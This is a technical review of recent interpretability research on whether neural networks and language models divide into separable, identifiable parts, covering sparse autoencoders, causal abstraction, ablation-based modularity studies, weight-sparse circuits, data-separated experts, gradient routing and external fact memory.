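In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) studied what would make the results of sparse autoencoders repeatable. They call a sparse autoencoder identifiable if two runs with unlimited data give nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from order and sign. The codes can differ even when the dictionary is the same. Suppose a dictionary has directions for "red", "light" and "red light", and the third lies exactly midway between the other two. The same activations can then be coded as "red" plus "light", or as "red light" alone. Nelson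 and colleagues prove that some dictionaries always allow a different code that reconstructs the activations equally well.

Their positive theorem rules this out under four conditions. Reconstruction error must be low. Features must occur in varied combinations, so that no two always appear together, and their strengths must vary enough. Finally, the features active in any two inputs must be nearly perpendicular as a group, which they express as

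(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z that uses only those features, where D is the dictionary and δ is small. The "red light" example fails this test, because "red" plus "light" minus the right amount of "red light" is a nonzero code that produces nothing. When the conditions hold, the disagreement between runs shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does.

To fit the autoencoder to the theory, Nelson and colleagues allowed negative codes, penalised overlap between features and used an encoder that refines its answer in several steps. On artificial data, the agreement between the features that two runs activated rose from 0.11 to 0.997, where 1 is perfect. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, negative codes alone raised it from 0.40 to 0.63, but the full set of changes lowered it to 0.38, which they attribute to difficulties in training. The theorem's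 guarantee is also weaker for Pythia, where the reconstruction error was 0.148, compared with 0.001 on the simpler artificial data. As in causal representation learning, even perfect agreement between runs would not prove that the features are the right ones.

### Why a good sparse fit does not identify a concept

The deeper objection, that different concepts can explain the same data equally well, applies to activations as well as pictures. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives an example. Suppose an activation takes two values, u and v, equally often. One explanation has two concepts, c and d, each present half the time, where c always produces u and d always produces v. Another has concept a present three-quarters of the time and b one-quarter. When a is present, it produces u two-thirds of the time and v otherwise, while b always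 produces v. Both explanations give u half the time, since ¾ × ⅔ = ½. But when the activation is v, the concept must be d under the first explanation, while a and b are equally likely under the second.

A sparsity penalty is an assumption about which explanation is right, and like the assumptions that Locatello's theorem showed to be necessary, it may be wrong. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that a sparse autoencoder's low reconstruction error shows that a sparse description fits, but not that it is the only one that does. A label that predicts when a feature is active shows only that the two are correlated. To separate sentiment from topic, a researcher needs data in which one changes without the other.

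Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, try to define what a feature should correspond to. They treat concepts such as tense or topic as hidden variables behind a text, and prove that a language model's activations are then approximately a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of the concepts given the text, log p(concept | text). The proof requires, among other things, that the concepts can be inferred from the text with near certainty. The result defines what a feature should represent, but separating the mixture into its components still relies on sparsity, so the problem of rival explanations remains.

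Using a feature to control the model is a harder test than checking whether it correlates with a concept. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most features tracked only one of these concepts, but a probe generally needed about ten features to reach its best performance on a concept. Changing the single best feature for one concept often affected other concepts too. A feature can therefore track only one concept and still fail to work as a separate module.

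Trained probes also found the known concepts considerably better than the autoencoders did. When the important concepts are known in advance, using a probe or training a network to compute through named concepts from the start is therefore a better choice. Autoencoders are more attractive when nobody knows which concepts to look for.

Researchers still dispute how useful autoencoder features are for control. Wu and colleagues found in *AxBench* that prompting and other simple methods steer language models better than these features. *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford page, cites a reply whose title claims that sparse autoencoders can outperform those methods. The evidence is better that concepts from inside a network can be useful in general. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues cite work by Schut and colleagues in which such concepts improved the play of chess grandmasters.

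### A flexible enough map fits any algorithm

Interventions can also test whether a network implements a whole algorithm. Under causal abstraction, it does if changing the algorithm's variables has the same effect on the output as making the matching changes to the network's activations. For example, a language model should complete "Ann and Ben found a mango. Ben gave it to" with "Ann". A simple algorithm for this stores one variable, whether the giver was named first or second, and outputs the other person's name.

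To test whether a network uses that variable, researchers run the network on this sentence and on another in which the first person named is the giver. An invertible function, the alignment map, translates both sets of activations into new coordinates, some of which the researchers assign to the variable. They copy the values of those coordinates from the second run into the first, translate the result back into activations, and run the rest of the network. If the algorithm describes the network correctly, the answer should change from "Ann" to "Ben". The share of swaps that give the predicted answer is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Researchers train the map to maximize this accuracy, then test the map on new examples.

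Most researchers allow only linear maps, but the definition doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that without a restriction on the maps, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that solves the task. They assume that the possible inputs can be listed, that every layer preserves all the information about the input, that every output is reachable from every layer, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Intuitively, each input produces distinct activations, so a sufficiently complicated map can treat them as an entry in a lookup table and produce whatever result the algorithm requires.

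The experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. With a flexible map, Sutter and colleagues reached almost 100% accuracy on the name task in language models with random, untrained weights. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, yet the most flexible map worked nearly perfectly at every stage. Evidently, the map was doing much of the computation attributed to the network. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, so the simplicity of the map that works is still informative.

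A linear map may miss variables that the network stores in a more complicated way, while an unrestricted map can find variables that the network does not use. Nobody has a principled rule for how complex a map to allow. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) partly defends linear maps on the grounds that no pretrained large language model was then known to store a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do. Linearity is therefore a reasonable working assumption for language models, but the lack of counterexamples could partly reflect where researchers have looked.

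### What it takes to say that a network contains a concept

The claim that a network contains the concept "red light" means little unless it limits how the concept may be read out, for instance to a linear probe, and the same search fails in an untrained copy of the network. If any function may be used, the camera image contains the concept, and so does every layer that preserves the information in its input. Label scores alone cannot distinguish trained from untrained networks in this way, since Heap and colleagues obtained plausible labels for features of randomly initialised language models.

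The claim should also match the evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues give the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. If changing the activations makes the model refuse more often, this shows only that the change affects refusal on the prompts tested, not that the researchers have found *the* mechanism of refusal or that the change will still work against a new kind of attack.

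## Do ordinary networks divide themselves into modules?

A single feature can track one concept and still fail to work as a separate part, but larger parts might separate better. A network that has learned grammar, arithmetic and everyday physics could use the same neurons for all three, or training could have given each its own group without anyone designing the division. If such groups exist, an engineer could study or repair one without disturbing the others.

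### How to measure a division nobody designed

Neuroscientists have a strict test for modules, called a double dissociation. Damage to one region of the brain impairs one ability and spares another, and damage to a second region does the reverse. Researchers can run the same test on a network by ablation, which means disabling some neurons, often by setting their activations to zero, and then measuring the accuracy on each task.

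Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turn the result into one number. Disabling part A lowers accuracy on its own task by s_A and on the other task by c_A, and disabling part B gives s_B and c_B in the same way. The double dissociation index is

max(min(s_A, s_B) − max(c_A, c_B), 0).

It is positive only if the smaller of the two intended drops exceeds the larger of the two unintended ones.

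Measuring overlap takes less computation. Researchers list the neurons that matter most for each of two tasks, then divide the number on both lists by the number on at least one. The result is weaker evidence of modularity, because short lists can differ even when both tasks need the same parts of the network.

Both measures usually treat the neuron as the natural unit, and that choice can decide the verdict. Suppose a tiny driving network must decide whether to brake and which way to steer. Let p be 1 for a red light and −1 for a green one, and let q be 1 for a left bend and −1 for a right one, with all four combinations equally common. The network has two neurons:

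h₁ = p + q and h₂ = p − q.

The network brakes if h₁ + h₂ = 2p is positive and steers left if h₁ − h₂ = 2q is positive. With h₁ disabled, the braking sum becomes p − q and the steering sum becomes q − p. Both sums still have the right sign when p and q differ, but they are zero when p and q are equal, so the network performs at chance in those cases. Accuracy falls from 100% to 75% on both tasks. Disabling h₂ lowers accuracy by the same amount on both tasks, so the index is 0 and the network appears to have no modules.

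We can also disable a direction instead of a neuron. Removing the direction in which h₁ and h₂ rise together deletes p and leaves the activations (q, −q). Braking accuracy falls to 50%, the level of guessing, while steering stays perfect. Removing the perpendicular direction reduces steering to guessing and leaves braking perfect. The index is now 0.5, the maximum when guessing is right half the time. Both tests use the same weights and differ only in their coordinates.

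### Four kinds of task in six language models

The broadest evidence for modules comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They gave 46 tasks to six models that had been trained to follow instructions and had 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Neuroscientists associate each of these four domains with a different network in the human brain.

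Each task consisted of pairs of problems that differ in one detail that changes the answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For every neuron, the researchers computed

(activation on the original − activation on the altered version) × gradient,

where the gradient measures how strongly the model's preference for the original answer depends on that neuron. A neuron scores highly only if it registers the change and also influences the answer. For each task, they kept the top 0.1%, between about 1,300 and 2,500 neurons.

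Overlap averaged 12.9% between tasks of the same kind and 3.0% between tasks of different kinds. This means two tasks of the same kind share roughly 23% of their top neurons, and two of different kinds share roughly 6%. Two random lists of this length would have an overlap of only about 0.05%, so even tasks of different kinds share far more neurons than chance would produce.

Han and colleagues then tested whether these neurons matter. While a model worked on one task, they took the top neurons from another and gave them the activations that belong to the altered problem. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks were of the same kind and by 2.5 when they were not. The separation was sharpest for language:

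| Source of the neurons | Drop on other tasks of the same kind (points) | Drop on tasks of different kinds (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant.

These drops are large partly because the swapped activations push the model towards the wrong answer. In one of the models, Han and colleagues also tried setting the neurons to zero or to their average value. Accuracy on tasks of the same kind fell by 6 to 9 points for language and formal reasoning, and by less than 4 for physical and social reasoning. The pattern across tasks remained, but the model kept most of its accuracy without these neurons. The separation also applies mainly to the most influential neurons. For the top 0.1%, the overlap between tasks of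 the same kind was more than four times the overlap between tasks of different kinds. For the top 5%, it was only 1.4 times.

Tasks of the same kind also share vocabulary and format, which could produce the grouping without any shared computation. To check this, Han and colleagues ran the analysis on the smallest GPT-2, which handles the language tasks but fails the reasoning ones. Overlap between tasks of the same kind was 2.67 times the overlap between tasks of different kinds, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.57 and was only borderline significant. The researchers conclude that the modules depend on a model's ability to solve the tasks.

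The control supports that conclusion but can't establish it. GPT-2 tended to rank the same answer first for both versions of a problem, which leaves the method little to trace, and it is also nearly 200 times smaller than the smallest of the six models. In a separate check, the similarity of the prompts explained only part of the grouping.

Han and colleagues suggest that training produces this division because it reduces interference between skills. If arithmetic and grammar use separate neurons, an update that improves one is less likely to damage the other. Saving energy, one proposed reason for specialised regions in brains, doesn't explain the division here, because nothing in a language model's training penalises active neurons. The claim that the models mirror the human brain needs some caution. The researchers assigned the 46 tasks to brain networks by what each network is generally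 known to do, and many of the tasks have not been tested on people in a scanner.

### Separable directions in shared neurons

Saha and colleagues looked for modules that do not correspond to groups of neurons. They compared grouping a layer's neurons directly with grouping its coordinates after a rotation or after a more general linear map, which can also stretch and skew them.

They first trained small recurrent networks, which process their input step by step, on 11 tasks each, all used in neuroscience. One task was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and another was to pick the stronger of two stimuli. In networks with the common activation function tanh, the index for this pair was 0.00 for groups of neurons, 0.37 after a rotation and 0.47 after a linear map. With softplus instead, the index reached 0.59 for groups of neurons alone. A minor design choice can therefore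 determine whether the modules are visible in single neurons.

In a second experiment, each network received noisy signals about motion and colour, and a cue indicated which to report. A linear map separated the two tasks, but groups of neurons and rotations did not. Removing the motion subspace (a set of directions) cut accuracy on motion from 87% to 51% and left colour at 84%. Removing the colour subspace cut accuracy on colour from 87% to 56% and left motion at 85%. Deleting the single direction that best predicted the motion signal changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, even though that direction predicted the signal well.

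Saha and colleagues have good evidence that their learned map finds the separation instead of creating it. This needed checking because a flexible enough map can match almost any algorithm to a network. Random maps with the same amount of stretching gave an index near zero, as did maps trained on shuffled targets. The index never exceeded 0.06 for tasks that share a core computation, even with the most favourable settings.

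Saha and colleagues' evidence from larger networks is less direct. In the image model Swin-Base, they separated a picture's content from its artistic style and tested the separation by retrieving each picture's nearest neighbours. Matches in style were 16 times as common in the style subspace as in the content subspace. When they could only sort neurons into groups, the ratio was 1.1. Syntax and meaning separated similarly in language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, but content and style barely separated in the ResNet family of image models. Like a probe, retrieval cannot show that the network's behaviour depends on the information, and they name a behavioural test as the next step.

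### Subjects that a probe can read but nobody can cut out

In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) looked for modules at two levels of detail in three language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. One set of domains was academic: quantitative subjects, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. The other consisted of English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code.

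A neuron's selectivity for a domain was defined as its average activity on that domain divided by the sum of its averages on all four domains. A neuron with no preference scores 0.25. None of the 939,008 neurons scored above 0.60 for an academic subject, but 0.65% to 1.14% did for a language or code.

In the masking test, they set the 2% of neurons most selective for a domain to zero and measured the damage to all four domains. They subtracted the damage from masking an equally large random set, because disabling thousands of neurons anywhere does some harm. For languages and code, almost all the damage was to the masked domain. In the largest model, masking the Chinese neurons cut the typical probability of the correct next piece of Chinese text by a factor of about 5,000 and hardly changed the probability for English.

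For academic subjects, masking neurons hurt performance on the intended subject at most 2.4 times as much as on the others, on average. Armstrong and colleagues call this pattern flat, though the effect was still weakly selective. A probe could identify a question's subject with more than 85% accuracy, so the network contained this information even though no group of neurons was used almost exclusively for one subject.

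They also report that the neuron sets for different languages hardly overlap. This adds little evidence for modules, because a neuron that is highly selective for Chinese cannot also be highly selective for Spanish. The sets for academic subjects hardly overlapped either, yet they failed the masking test.

Armstrong and colleagues attribute the contrast to the granularity of the training data. Chinese text and Python code consist largely of different tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, so training on one mostly adjusts neurons that the other doesn't need. Biology and physics questions share English grammar and much of their vocabulary, so training on either adjusts the same neurons. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training models on differently mixed data.

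Even the clean modules do not always match their labels. Masking the "code" neurons lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 16 to 24 points more than masking random neurons did, although the problems were in English. Those neurons evidently do more than process code.

### When removing a part helps

Ablation can also improve a model. In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) removed attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. They scored every head on one set of examples, chose the best combination of up to three heads to remove, and tested that choice on new examples.

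Accuracy rose for all three models, each with about 3 billion parameters, on all four tasks. The largest gain was in arithmetic, where SmolLM3 went from 70.4% to 83.5% on 1,000 new problems. Most gains were under 3 points, and some of the smallest could be noise.

Nguyen and colleagues use a simplified model to show how successful training could produce such heads. Two tasks share an input U, which is 1 or −1 at random. Task A should ignore U, while task B should multiply it by a. If the model multiplies U by β in both tasks, the squared errors are β² and (a − β)². Their sum is smallest at β = a/2, where each task has an error of a²/4. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training can concentrate this compromise in one head. Removing that head sets β to 0, so the error on task A falls to 0 and the error on task B rises to a².

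The head in this model is a localized source of interference, not a localized capability. It helps with one task and harms the other, so it is not a module for either. The proof assumes a single layer with ready-made features and heavily restricted weights, and Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that the same mechanism explains the gains in real models.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

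*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest warning against judging a network's organisation by its performance. The paper uses a picture of a skull from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. A small network drew each image by turning each pixel's position into a colour. Visitors picked the images they liked, and the software mutated the networks behind them, sometimes adding neurons.

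Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into regular layers without changing what it computes. They then trained a second network with the same layers to reproduce the skull, starting from random weights and using gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error. The two networks produce pictures that look identical. Because the input is only a position, they could also draw each neuron's response as a picture and compare the networks neuron by neuron.

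In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons handle the outline, the eyes and the mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. The trained network shows no symmetry until its output layer. Its neurons form a patchwork, and changing a weight distorts the whole image. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because unconnected mechanisms handle what could be a single idea, such as the shape of half a skull, and entangled because changing one aspect of the picture disturbs others.

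Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the trained network was orderly in other coordinates, like the driving network with two neurons. They looked along the directions in which the activations varied most and still found disorder. They then changed many weights at once in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on using neurons as coordinates. The evolved network's skull still changed in meaningful ways, but the trained network's did not.

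The same contrast appeared with a butterfly and an apple, and the disorder remained with a more conventional activation function. But each network learned only one picture, and a single skull is little evidence that symmetry is a rule. Kumar and colleagues concede that training on many skulls might produce a unified representation. Gradient descent may not be the cause of the disorder, since evolution towards a fixed target image also produced bloated networks in earlier work. The visitors' free exploration may have mattered more than the algorithm.

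The paper's evidence about language models is indirect. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had a separate procedure for each. GPT-4 could do both, which might mean that the procedures had merged or that it had more of them. The skull example shows that networks that behave identically can be very different inside, but it doesn't show how common this is in models trained on vast and varied data.

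### Why the results can all be true

The findings of Han and colleagues and Armstrong and colleagues seem to conflict most directly. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that modules form "where and only where training data was modular at the token level". Han and colleagues found separation between physical and social reasoning, even though both kinds of problem were in English. The word "only" is probably too strong, but the experiments also differ in several ways. Grammar, addition and guessing someone's feelings require different operations, while exam questions in biology and history both mostly require recalling a fact and choosing an option. Han and colleagues also used much larger models and selected a few neurons by their influence on the answer. Armstrong and colleagues selected a share 20 times as large by activity alone, and a neuron can be active without affecting the answer.

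Both teams tested neurons, so a negative result from either does not rule out modules that are subspaces. The probe that recognised academic subjects shows that the subjects differ along some directions, but not whether removing one subject's directions would spare the others. A good predictor may have little effect when removed, since deleting the best predictor of the motion signal did almost nothing.

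The skull example raises a problem for the positive results too. If a model had one mechanism for counting bricks and another for counting apples, the two tasks would use different neurons and pass a double dissociation test as two modules, although one shared counter would be the better design. Low overlap is therefore a sign of good organisation only between tasks that have little computation in common. Even then, each task may be badly organised internally, since a model could keep arithmetic apart from grammar and still do arithmetic with a patchwork of special cases.

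All five studies disabled or altered part of a network and measured what changed. None tested whether the part could be replaced or reused in another system, as a module in the full sense can be. Some training methods impose modules from the start to make such replacement and reuse possible.

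## Can training force a network into separable parts?

Ordinary training adjusts every weight to reduce the same error. Nothing stops a network from spreading one computation across thousands of neurons, or from using one neuron for several computations. Modules sometimes arise, but engineers can't count on them. Researchers have therefore changed the training. Some forbid most connections between neurons, some reserve parts of the network for chosen material, and some move facts out of the weights and into a database.

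### A network with almost no connections

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing nearly all of their weights to be zero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

Their procedure starts with a dense network, in which any weight can be nonzero. After every training step, it keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the others to zero, and it gradually lowers the number it keeps. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

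Even a sparse model contains many weights that are irrelevant to a given task. To isolate the relevant ones, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. In one, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A pruning procedure searches for the smallest set of nodes, such as neurons and attention channels, that can still do the task. It freezes every other node at its average activation, so they carry no information about the input. The target is an average loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the correct token. The surviving nodes and the weights between them form a circuit.

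The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections, and it works in two steps:

1. An early layer turns the opening quotation mark into two numbers. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it acts as a detector. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head computes a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where vᵢ is the type number at position i and the attention aᵢ grows with the detector's value there. The detector is high only at the opening mark, so the sum is close to that mark's type. A positive sum makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative sum a single one.

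Knowing a circuit in this detail lets researchers predict the model's mistakes. Another circuit chooses between one closing bracket and two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the text so far. Suppose the signal is 1 at each open bracket and 0 elsewhere. A nested list with two open brackets in 10 tokens averages 0.2, and a flat list with one averages 0.1. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens with no more open brackets, its average falls to 0.05, below that of the short flat list. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the full model fails on long nested lists, and that dense models of similar ability do too.

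Averaged over the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall loss. Freezing only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on its task, so the task depends on them. An engineer still could not extract a circuit as a separate module. The four main components of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and closing strings uses only nine of those connections. Gao and colleagues interpreted just three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

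A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, both in training and in use. Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they doubt that such models will ever match the best dense ones. Leo Gao, the lead author, explains in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that they chose to set weights to zero because it is a simple way to ensure that parts don't interfere, though it comes at a "terrible cost".

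Another use, which might take less compute, is to train a small sparse model as a companion to a dense one, with learned maps that translate activations between them. In an early test, Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's activations for quotation-mark type and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark.

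### Do small circuits describe the whole model?

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment on models trained on simple stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits, but pruning could produce circuits that the full model did not use. In one test, Drori invented a nonsense rule under which "is" had to follow a sentence about a man and "when" a sentence about a woman. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the required word a probability above 95%. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. The model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, so pruning must have assembled the circuit from parts that do other things.

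Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". The two people always had opposite genders in the examples used for pruning, so a circuit could succeed by using Leo's gender or by reversing Mia's. When both people had the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it could not have been reversing the second person's gender. Many of the pruned circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability in those cases.

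This problem comes from the pruning and doesn't show that sparse training fails. Drori also set the removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages, which gave smaller but perhaps less faithful circuits. As with flexible alignment maps, a powerful enough search can find an algorithm that the network does not run.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested single weights without choosing a task. They set one weight to zero and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short rules to describe those places, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'".

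To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applies and measured the recovery, the share of the lost performance that returns. They then restored it only where the rule does not apply, and called the share that returns the inverse. A weight passes if

min(recovery, 1 − inverse) ≥ 0.75

and the rule applies to at most half of all positions. Without that limit, the rule "everywhere" would pass for every weight. The test also has to succeed reliably on text that the language model did not see when it wrote the rule.

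In OpenAI's sparse model, 15% of the nonzero weights passed, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. Two of Drori's models allow a fairer comparison because they share the same architecture and training text. In those, 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. These percentages depend heavily on which language model writes the rules, but the order of the four models did not change.

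Sparsity clearly helps, but most of the surviving weights still have no explanation that passes. The rules refer only to nearby tokens, so a weight with a broader role fails even if its role is clear. A rule also describes when a weight matters but not what it computes.

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to get the benefit without training a sparse model, by approximating a weight matrix W in an existing dense model as a product AB of two sparse matrices. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few places and writes to a few others. They applied this to one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B, a model far larger than any of OpenAI's sparse ones, and to all the attention and feed-forward matrices of the smallest GPT-2 at once. Their circuits generally needed fewer connections than those from competing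 methods, and fitting the units took less than 1% of the data. However, the method rewrites a dense network in sparser terms without making the network's own parts any more separate.

### Experts that never see each other's data

Many large language models are already divided into parts. In these mixture-of-experts models, each layer contains several small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them to process each token. Developers usually train all the experts together on the same data, so an expert doesn't necessarily have a function that a person could name.

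In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) gave each expert its own data instead. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on public text. For each of seven further collections, including news, code and mathematics, they copied the model's feed-forward networks and trained the copy on that collection alone. The original networks were frozen but took part in the computation during this training, so each copy learned to work with the public model, and indirectly with the other copies, even though the copies were never trained together. In a smaller version with four experts, training the copies without the original lowered the average score from 46.7 to 38.8.

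The router needs no joint training either. Each expert has a list of numbers rᵢ, learned from its own data. The expert's score for a token with activations x is rᵢ·x. To merge the experts, an engineer stacks their lists into one router, which sends each token to the highest-scoring experts. The engineer can later remove an expert by deleting it and its list.

The merged model averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model. In the four-expert version, separate training scored 47.8, compared with 46.3 for joint training with the same amount of computation. Joint training on all the data, with twice the computation, reached 51.5. The merged model also takes more computation to run, since it uses 20 billion parameters for each token.

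When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, news writing got worse and unrelated tasks hardly changed. The removal guarantees that no weight trained on those news articles remains, which matters to a publisher who withdraws permission, but the model may still be able to write news. An expert holds only what its data adds to the public model, which was very little for news. Although Shi and colleagues had filtered news out of the public training text, the public model scored 76.0 on news writing, compared with 80.7 for the merged model. In mathematics, the scores were 8.2 and 48.5.

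### Choosing which weights a text may change

Gradient routing achieves a similar separation inside a single network. The method, introduced in *Gradient Routing* (Cloud et al., 2024), lets a developer choose which part of the network learns from which text. It does this by masking the gradients, which determine how each weight changes, according to the content of the training text.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used a refined version to build a model whose knowledge of biology they could remove. They reserved some neurons and attention heads in every layer. For text labelled as biology, they computed the gradients as usual and then replaced

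(g_reserved, g_rest) with (g_reserved, 0),

so that only the reserved part learned from it. For text labelled as something else, they switched the reserved part off, and the rest of the network learned to work without it. Unlabelled text trained everything. At the end they set the reserved weights to zero.

Routing was tested on a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, and compared with filtering biology out of the training text. At any given level of performance on other subjects, the routed model was worse at biology than the filtered models, as intended. Routing needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

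Routing also works better than filtering when some text is mislabelled. A filter misses mislabelled biology text, which then trains the whole network. With routing, unlabelled text from the target domain still mostly changed the reserved weights, probably because those weights already held what was useful for predicting it. In a separate test with English and Spanish stories, less knowledge of Spanish ended up outside the reserved weights as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. All of these models are tiny, so the trend may not continue in larger ones.

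A model can hide knowledge without losing it, so Shilov and colleagues retrained the stripped model on biology to see how fast the knowledge returned. It needed 92 million tokens to reach the level of an ordinary model, while a model whose knowledge was suppressed after training needed only 13 million. The most strictly filtered model also needed 92 million, so the stripped model had about as little of the knowledge as if it had never been trained on the articles. Armstrong and colleagues could not remove academic subjects cleanly from ordinary networks, but this result suggests that training can create a division that would not otherwise arise.

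Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, applied a related idea to passages that a model memorises word for word. They argue that memorisation often relies on general abilities, so removing a passage after training damages those abilities too. Their training method isolates repeated text in neurons set aside for it. Their experiments are small, and the method needs records of which training examples are duplicates.

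Somebody still has to decide in advance which neurons belong to biology. Meng, Tang and Wong (2026), in *CORTEX*, let the gradients decide. They divide each weight matrix of a dense model into groups, such as the channels of one attention head. Every group divides its membership between a shared module and one specialised module per domain, in proportions that add up to 1. Two scores guide the proportions:

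- The shared score is the average cosine similarity between the gradients of different domains. It is high if all domains want to change the group in the same direction.
- The score for one domain is that domain's share of the total gradient size, minus its average cosine similarity with the other domains.

Suppose the domains are biomedicine, law and code. In one group, the biomedical gradient has size 8, the other two have size 1, and their directions are unrelated. The biomedical score is 8/10 − 0 = 0.8 and the shared score is 0, so the group moves towards the biomedical module. In another group, all three gradients are identical. The shared score is 1 and each specialised score is 1/3 − 1 = −2/3, so the group becomes shared. As a result, each specialised module learns mainly from its own domain, and the shared module learns from all three.

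Meng and colleagues removed one module at a time and measured how much the loss rose on its own domain and on the others. For comparison, they trained models with random, fixed membership:

| Model | CORTEX, own domain | CORTEX, other domains | Random, own domain | Random, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 0.190 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.156 | 0.011 | 0.037 | 0.011 |
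| Qwen3-32B | 0.166 | 0.006 | 0.030 | 0.010 |

The modules are very selective, but removing one does little harm. A rise of 0.166 in loss lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 15%, so a 32-billion-parameter model without its "legal" module still predicts legal text well. Most of the Qwen models' knowledge presumably came from earlier training, and much of it is probably stored in shared groups. That would make CORTEX a poor way to delete a subject, though it may still help researchers find where a model specialises.

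Separation did not reduce accuracy here. CORTEX beat the best competing method in nine of 12 comparisons on practical benchmarks with the Qwen models. On the artificial tasks given to the smallest model, leaving out the shared module lowered accuracy from 97.6% to 95.6% and made the specialised modules less selective. Parts seem to separate better when a shared module handles the work they have in common. CORTEX still needs a domain label for every training example.

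### One fact, from training to deletion

Biology is a large and vaguely defined subject to remove. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) instead worked with single facts and kept them out of the weights. Their group later called models trained this way limited memory language models. Their example is a sentence saying that Napoleon was born on 15 August 1769 in Ajaccio, Corsica.

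*Training.* Before training, an existing language model, much larger than the one to be trained, goes through the text and marks facts that can be written as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Napoleon, birthplace) → Ajaccio. It stores each one in a database and inserts a lookup into the sentence just before the answer. The main model then learns to predict the text, but the answer doesn't count towards its loss:

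loss = −Σ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens), summed over every token xₜ outside the looked-up answers.

Training rewards the model for writing the query at the right moment and for continuing sensibly once the answer is there, but not for predicting "Ajaccio".

When someone asks the finished model for a biography of Napoleon, it writes the query "Napoleon, birthplace". A search program finds the closest entry in the database and inserts "Ajaccio", and the model continues writing. The search compares meanings, so "place of birth" can work too.

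If the entry gives the wrong town, an editor can correct it, and the next lookup returns the right town without anyone having to retrain the model.

To remove a fact, an editor deletes its entry. The search rejects poor matches, so a later query for that fact should return nothing. The model can then only guess from what its weights contain. A thorough editor would also look for other entries that reveal the fact, such as one listing Napoleon among the people born in Ajaccio.

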